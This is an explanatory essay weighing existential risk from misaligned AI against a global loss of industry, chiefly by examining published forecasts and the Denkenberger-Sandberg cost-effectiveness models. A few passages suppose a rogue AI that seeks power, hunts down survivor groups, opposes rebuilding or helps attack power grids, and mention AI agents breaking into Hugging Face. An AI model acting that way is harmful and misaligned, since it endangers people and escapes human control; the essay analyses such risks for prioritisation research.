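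A civilization could recover its technology but end up with worse government. Haydn Belfield summarized his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* in a comment on the video. He thinks extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely after a collapse, though nobody can rule them out. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. Denkenberger and colleagues similarly fear that the trauma could lead to a global totalitarian government. Luke Kemp's chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* links inequality and exploitative rulers to fragility. If he is right, a harsher society might also be more likely to collapse again.

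### A race against the next disaster

A weakened humanity might not survive a second catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or an enormous volcanic eruption. The danger depends on how long recovery takes. If recovery has a constant chance r of happening each year and a fatal second disaster has a constant chance d, the chance that the disaster comes first is roughly:

d ÷ (d + r)

The values in the table are invented.

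| Average time to recover | Average time until a fatal disaster | Chance that the disaster comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 100,000 years | 0.5% |
| 500 years | 10,000 years | 5% |
| 5,000 years | 100,000 years | 5% |
| 5,000 years | 10,000 years | 33% |

Natural disasters able to cause extinction are probably rare, because humans have survived for 200,000 years. If such a disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, humanity would have had about two chances in a billion of surviving that long. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 14%. The rows with 100,000 years are therefore more realistic for natural disasters alone.

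But survivors of a modern collapse would face dangers that prehistoric people did not, including leftover nuclear weapons and disease samples in abandoned laboratories. Their descendants might also fight new wars as they rebuilt.

### When the cause of the disaster is still there

A disaster is permanent only if every attempt at recovery fails. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to restore today's institutions or technology, as long as people regain the capacity for a viable future. A solar storm is over before rebuilding starts, but a misaligned AI might still be there to oppose the rebuilding.

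Such an AI system could also undermine Rodriguez's reassuring calculation. Droughts and local diseases would strike different groups of survivors at different times, but the system could search for every group.

AI systems need electricity and computer chips, so a takeover that wrecked industry could also disable the system behind it. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI. Whether governments would dare depends on the food supply. They might accept a blackout that would kill a few million people as a terrible last resort, but hesitate until it was too late if it would kill five billion. Preparing to feed people without industry could therefore also make it easier to resist a hostile AI.

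The usual comparison of permanence is also somewhat biased against AI. Carlsmith counts an AI takeover only if it permanently disempowers almost everyone, so every takeover is permanent by definition. A loss of industry counts once the power has been off for long enough, even if it is later restored. A fairer comparison would use the share of cases in which people fail to regain control after an AI system seeks power and does enormous damage. Nobody has seen such a case, so that share may be well below 100%.

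Suppose the answer is half. A loss of industry would be permanent just as often only if a fatal second disaster were as likely as recovery to come first. If such disasters came once in 100,000 years on average, recovery would also have to take 100,000 years on average, about ten times as long as people have farmed. Slow recovery from a solar storm is therefore very unlikely to make the two risks equal.

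For the loss of industry to be permanent that often, something other than delay would usually have to prevent recovery. Without easily accessible coal, it might be impossible to industrialize again, even with wood, dams and scrap metal. A government that benefited from the collapse might keep people from rebuilding, but it would have to last for a very long time. Or the original cause might keep returning, for example if enemies destroyed each new power station.

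## What the published numbers imply

The earlier tables used invented figures to show how a ranking works. Many people have published real estimates of the danger from AI, but few have done so for a loss of industry, and most estimates of that second risk come from one small group.

### Surveys that left dependence out

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at 1 in 6. Misaligned AI accounted for 1 in 10, more than all his other risks combined. Loss of industry has no entry and could only belong in one of two catch-all categories, for other dangers that people create (1 in 50) and for dangers that nobody has foreseen (1 in 30). These were one philosopher's judgments in 2020, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

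In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions of 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

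The tournament also had questions about nuclear weapons, natural and engineered diseases, and causes outside human control, but no separate question about a loss of industry. A forecaster who expected a nuclear war to kill mainly by cutting off electricity would have counted those deaths under nuclear weapons.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and gave different groups different versions of a question about catastrophic risk from AI. One group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 10%. Another group estimated the chance that AI would cause such an outcome in any way, and their median answer was 5%, even though their question covered more possibilities. Because wording can change the answers this much, small differences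 between surveys mean very little.

Lists written for governments and businesses do include infrastructure. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 leaders and experts how severe various risks would be. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, well above "disruptions to critical infrastructure". Neither entry quite matches the risks compared here. The first includes any serious harm from AI, intended or not, and the second includes failures far smaller than a worldwide loss of industry.

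The report that comes closest to covering both risks is *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation*, which Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015. It lists both AI and "global system collapse", an economic or social collapse across the world. It gives AI a 0 to 10% chance of ending human life, or causing a collapse without recovery, within a century. It gives no figure for global system collapse.

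Many experts take AI seriously as a threat, but we can't conclude from this that they rank it above technology dependence, because hardly anybody asked them to compare the two. Most of the lists leave out a loss of industry, perhaps because it seemed unlikely or was already counted under war and natural disasters.

### The most direct comparison

In a 2021 paper, Denkenberger, Sandberg and two colleagues compared the two risks by asking how much of humanity's future an extra dollar would save. The dollar could go to AI safety research or to preparing people to feed themselves and stay in contact after industry had failed. These preparations would not prevent the failure.

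Denkenberger and colleagues measure harm as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential. A 10% loss could mean a one in ten chance of losing everything, or a future that is certain to be a tenth worse. They built two models with almost the same structure but different inputs. Model 1 relies mainly on Denkenberger's own estimates and a poll at a conference, and Model 2 on estimates by Sandberg, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both models cover the loss of nearly all industry worldwide and the loss of a tenth of it.

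| Average input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Share of the future lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that harm the preparations would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Chance per year of losing a tenth of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Share of the future lost if it happens | 13% | 0.4% |
| Share of that harm the preparations would prevent | 12% | 5% |
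| Years the preparations would stay useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost of the preparations | $30 million | $50 million |

A simplified version of the calculation uses only these averages and the global loss. In Model 1, such a loss has about a 7.5% chance of happening in 25 years and would mean losing 16% of the future, so the average harm is 1.2% of the future. Preventing 40% of that harm saves about 0.48% of the future for $30 million, or 0.016% per million dollars. The same steps in Model 2 give about 0.00008% per million dollars, about 200 times less.

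The AI side of the comparison adapts an older model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project. A companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, sets out the inputs in detail. It estimates the risk from AI in two ways. One multiplies the total existential risk over a century (16%) by AI's share of it (26%), and the other estimates the AI risk directly (8%). The first method counts for two-thirds of the answer, so the average is:

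(16% × 26% × 2/3) + (8% × 1/3) ≈ 5.4%

The model then assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems exist, and that doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. Each extra researcher would therefore prevent an average of 0.006%. The next person to join would do 1.4 times as much as that average, because later recruits add less, and would eventually bring the number of extra researchers to 2.3. At $6 million for a career, the benefit per million dollars is:

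5.4% × 0.006% × 1.4 × 2.3 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.00017%

On these rough figures, a million dollars spent on AI safety does about twice as much good as a million spent on preparations in Model 2, but about a hundredth as much in Model 1. The figures match the 2021 results only approximately, because AI safety looks about twice as cost-effective in the 2022 version.

The full models replace most of these averages with ranges. The computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this up to 32,000 times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. Denkenberger and colleagues used a variant, median Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into slices of equal probability and takes the middle of every slice, so that no part of the range is missed by chance. They could then count how often preparing for a loss of industry did more good per dollar than AI safety.

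### Why the first dollars do so well

The result depends heavily on past spending. Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, as in the opening section's example, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. They estimate that people had spent less than $100,000 directly on preparing for a loss of industry, mostly as volunteers' time. The next dollar would therefore do 300 times as much good as the 30 millionth. They compare both dollars with one added to AI safety after $3 billion of spending.

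| Dollar spent on preparations | Model 1: value relative to AI safety | Model 1: confidence that it beats AI safety | Model 2: value relative to AI safety | Model 2: confidence that it beats AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
| The average one in the program | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The last one in the program | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

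In Model 2, the average dollar spent on preparations has a 76% chance of doing more good than one spent on AI safety, but its expected benefit is only a fifth as large. Both figures can be true because AI safety in this model resembles a gamble with a small chance of a very large benefit. Suppose that one project always saves 10 lives, while another has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The first project does better nine times out of ten, but the second saves ten times as many lives on average.

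Denkenberger and colleagues trust the confidence figures more than the ratios, because a few extreme runs can greatly change an average. That is a fair reason to be wary of a ratio like 5,000. But a donor who wants to do the most good on average can't ignore the ratios, and in Model 2 those ratios favor AI safety for most of the program.

The ratios also imply how much would be worth spending on preparations. If the last dollar of a $30 million program is 20 times as valuable as a dollar for AI safety, and returns are logarithmic, the two would be equally valuable once spending on preparations reached about $600 million. In Model 2, they would be equally valuable at about $2.5 million, a twentieth of the proposed program. Both models therefore support some spending, enough for a major international effort in the first case and a small research team in the second.

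A further test measured how pessimistic the inputs would have to be to reverse the result. The result reversed only when seven inputs in Model 1, or four in Model 2, were at the unfavorable end of their ranges at the same time. If the models are built correctly, this is good evidence that the next dollar would be well spent. It provides little evidence about the whole program, because the test covered only that dollar. The test also did not vary the inputs on the AI side.

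They still write that AI is the more important risk, but that preparing for a loss of industry is far more neglected. In the version they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they add that AI safety should receive more money in total. This is consistent with their results, since the roughly $40 million they propose for preparations is a little over 1% of $3 billion.

### From a yearly loss to a century's risk

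The 2021 paper does not calculate the total danger from a loss of industry, but its average inputs can be multiplied to give a rough figure. In Model 1, the expected loss of humanity's future each year is:

(0.3% × 16%) + (3% × 13%) = 0.048% + 0.39% ≈ 0.44%

If that continued for 100 years, the total would be a little over 35%. In Model 2, the yearly loss is:

(0.09% × 7%) + (0.4% × 0.4%) = 0.0063% + 0.0016% ≈ 0.008%

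Over a century, this comes to about 0.8%, and even that may be slightly too high. The paper's text gives 0.4% as Sandberg's average for the share of the future lost when a tenth of industry fails, but its table of inputs gives a range of 0.001% to 0.1%, with an average of about 0.03%. The smaller figure fits the paper's results better and would reduce the century's total to about 0.6%.

Ord puts the risk from misaligned AI at 10%. Model 1's estimate of the danger from a loss of industry is three and a half times that, and more than twice Ord's total for all existential risks. Model 2's estimate is less than a tenth of his AI figure. The two estimates come from co-authors on the same paper and differ by a factor of about 45, so which risk ranks higher depends on which estimate is right.

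Model 1 also fits badly with the authors' view that AI is the more important risk. Its 35% is more than six times the 5.4% that the companion paper uses for AI. They may not have noticed this because their method compares the value of a dollar spent on each risk and doesn't require them to calculate the total.

Part of the explanation is that the average of a very wide range can be far above its middle. Model 1 gives a range of 0.1% to 10% for the yearly chance of losing a tenth of industry. The middle value is 1%, since it is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top, but the average is about 3%. Using the middle values for both yearly chances, and changing nothing else, lowers the total for the century from 35% to about 14%. Averages are right for calculating expected harm, but here they depend on the top end of the range, which has the least evidence.

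### Eight answers about food

Nearly nine-tenths of the annual loss in Model 1 (0.39 of 0.44 percentage points) comes from losing a tenth of industry, not from a global failure. The estimate that such an event would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13% comes from a survey in which researchers estimated the effect of a 10% shortfall in the world's food, not a loss of industry.

According to the 2022 paper, the survey went to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. They included two of the paper's authors and four people affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the nonprofit that ran the survey. These two groups may overlap. ALLFED works on ways to feed people after a catastrophe, so its members have thought about the question more than most people, but they may also tend to see food shortages as especially dangerous.

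A food shortage is also an imperfect proxy for a loss of industry. Denkenberger and colleagues used the survey because losing a tenth of industry could cause a similar shortfall in food, and because either disaster might lead to instability and nuclear war. But they recognize that if rich countries lost their industry, people there would probably have to give up most of their meat. That could free enough animal feed to make up for a 10% fall in food production.

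Civilization's recovery from the two world wars is only weak evidence against the 13% estimate. The authors count a conventional world war among the events that could disable a tenth of industry. If both wars did so, and each had a 13% chance of permanently ruining humanity's future, the chance of avoiding that outcome both times would have been about 76%.

This estimate matters most for the ranking. Replacing the survey's 13% with Sandberg's 0.4%, and keeping all other inputs the same, would lower Model 1's total for the century from 35% to about 6%. That is below Ord's figure for AI and close to the one in the companion paper.

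### The conference poll

Denkenberger and colleagues took Model 1's estimate for a global loss of industry from the audience of a presentation at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. After the presentation, audience members estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential such a loss would destroy, first with current preparations and then after about $30 million more had been spent on them.

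Audience members could choose from four ranges: less than 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. Denkenberger and colleagues replaced each answer with a single value from near the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. Half of the audience chose the top range, which counted as 30%, so their answers contributed 15 of the 16 percentage points in the average. The average would have been about 6% if all of them had meant 10%, and about 51% if they had all meant 100%.

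The ranges distort the benefit of preparation even more. Someone who thought that $30 million would reduce the loss from 50% to 20% would have chosen the top range for both, so the poll would have recorded no benefit. Someone who thought it would reduce the loss from 11% to 9% would have moved from a range recorded as 30% to one recorded as 3%, so the poll would have recorded a 90% improvement. The authors calculated from the answers that preparations would prevent 40% of the harm, more than ten times Sandberg's 3%. The 40% figure could be too high or too low.

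Another reason for caution is that the audience had just heard a presentation about the danger, and many were already interested in humanity's long-term future. Grid engineers, farmers and historians might have answered very differently.

### The people behind the estimates

Denkenberger and Tieman, two of the four authors, were affiliated with ALLFED, which had done nearly all the work on preparing for a loss of industry and might receive some of the money the authors recommend spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism provided funding. The authors defend their estimates as representative because two of them had also published on AI safety and because, for one of the models, they asked people outside the field.

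These ties are a reason for others to check the estimates, but they do not show that the estimates are wrong. People often study an unusual disaster because they believe it is serious. However, Sandberg, who was not at ALLFED, gave much lower figures. His model may be the better guide for a skeptical reader, because it supports spending a small amount on preparations even with those figures.

Outside experts have evaluated the companion paper on food but not the one on industry. David Reinstein (2023) published extracts from three of the evaluations in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, said he would be surprised ever to read another paper with "such potential importance to global priorities". But he thought moving money away from AI safety because of this paper alone would be premature. He also wanted the authors to show that their program was better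 than doing nothing, since companies might develop the same foods anyway.

Companies are less likely to develop plans for a world without industry, so that objection has less force for the 2021 paper. Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgment, made a more serious criticism when she pointed out that the authors had not tested the structure of their model. The 2021 models also have nearly the same structure, so their agreement about the next dollar shows only that the result holds for two sets of inputs. Both could still omit the same important fact.

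The authors model the AI danger separately from the disaster they want to prepare for, so they probably leave out connections between the two risks. In reply to the evaluators, they accepted that nuclear war and advanced AI could interact in many ways. AI and power grids could too, if AI helps attackers or if grid operators can no longer work without it.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict how an action today will affect the distant future, and it treats this uncertainty as more important than any error in the inputs. The same uncertainty applies to AI safety, so it doesn't favor either option, but it makes a figure such as 88% much less certain than it appears.

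Considering only people alive now avoids having to guess what share of the distant future a blackout might destroy. On this basis, the paper estimates that AI safety would save a life on average for between $16 and $12,000, compared with $900 to $7,000 for good global health programs. It does not make the same calculation for a loss of industry, though a direct estimate of the lives saved would be valuable.

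### What has changed since 2021

The 2021 paper describes existing AI as "narrow" and gives the example of a system that plays the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable, so at least three of the paper's assumptions should be reexamined.

The first is spending on AI safety, which the 2022 paper put at about $10 million a year, using a source from 2017. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy alone had directed $336 million to AI safety research by September 2025. This is more than 30 years of funding at the old rate, but about a ninth of the $3 billion in the model.

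The model's $3 billion is roughly what 500 researchers would cost at $6 million each, so it represents the total spending expected before dangerous systems arrive, not the amount already spent. If the eventual total is $6 billion, an extra dollar will do about half as much good as the model assumes. If dangerous systems arrive when the total is $1 billion, an extra dollar spent before then could do three times as much good as the model assumes, provided researchers have time to use it.

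The models assume the preparations will remain useful for 20 to 25 years. But advanced AI could end their usefulness much sooner, as the 2022 paper says of preparations for food shortages, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a disaster. If that happened after five years, the preparations would be worth a fifth as much in Model 1, and the amount worth spending on them would fall from about $600 million to $120 million. In Model 2, they would be worth a quarter as much, and the amount would fall from about $2.5 million to $600,000. Shorter timelines would also leave less time for AI safety research, so the estimates of its value would need revision too.

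Cyberattacks could instead shift the result toward preparing for a global loss of industry. AI systems have become much better at hacking since 2021, though nobody has shown that they could cause a blackout lasting months. If AI made a global loss of industry ten times as likely in Model 2, the value of the last dollar spent on preparations would rise from a twentieth to about half that of a dollar spent on AI safety. But AI safety research might also reduce the risk of such an attack, and the model does not count that benefit.

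### The price of plans and the price of stronger grids

Preparations do well in these models partly because they cost so little. The communication system that Denkenberger and colleagues propose would cost about $5 million. It would have ten large shortwave radio stations that could send and receive messages across oceans, plus 4,000 small receivers with backup power. A receiver connected to a laptop and printer could print instructions. About 80% of the world's population would live within 40 kilometers of a receiver, which the researchers consider a day's journey without a motor vehicle.

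The instructions would explain how to make water safe, build a wood stove, make farm tools from scrap and convert a car so that an animal could pull it. The proposal is for people with no training to test them first. Governments would have to decide where people should go if their own area could not support them. The estimated cost of this planning is between $1 million and $30 million, the same as for a disaster that blocked the sun. That seems low if governments have to agree to accept refugees, since persuading them could be much harder than writing the plan.

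Protecting the grids themselves would cost far more. The paper cites an estimate of about $20 billion to protect the US grid against solar storms and nuclear pulses, and suggests around $100 billion for the whole world, which is 2,000 times the cost of the $50 million program. Protection against cyberattack would cost extra.

If the $100 billion prevented every global loss of industry for 25 years, which is more than it could do, it would save 1.2% of humanity's future using Model 1's averages. That is 0.000012% per million dollars, about a fourteenth of the rough figure for AI safety. Including the smaller failures that disable a tenth of industry would make the two almost equal, but that result depends on the eight survey answers. In Model 2, stronger grids would do less than a hundredth as much good per dollar as AI safety.

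The strongest result for preparations applies to radios, instructions and plans that hardly anyone has paid for yet, not to every way of reducing technology dependence. A government might still have good reasons to strengthen its grid, because this would help people during smaller storms and attacks that don't threaten humanity's future. Neither model includes those benefits.
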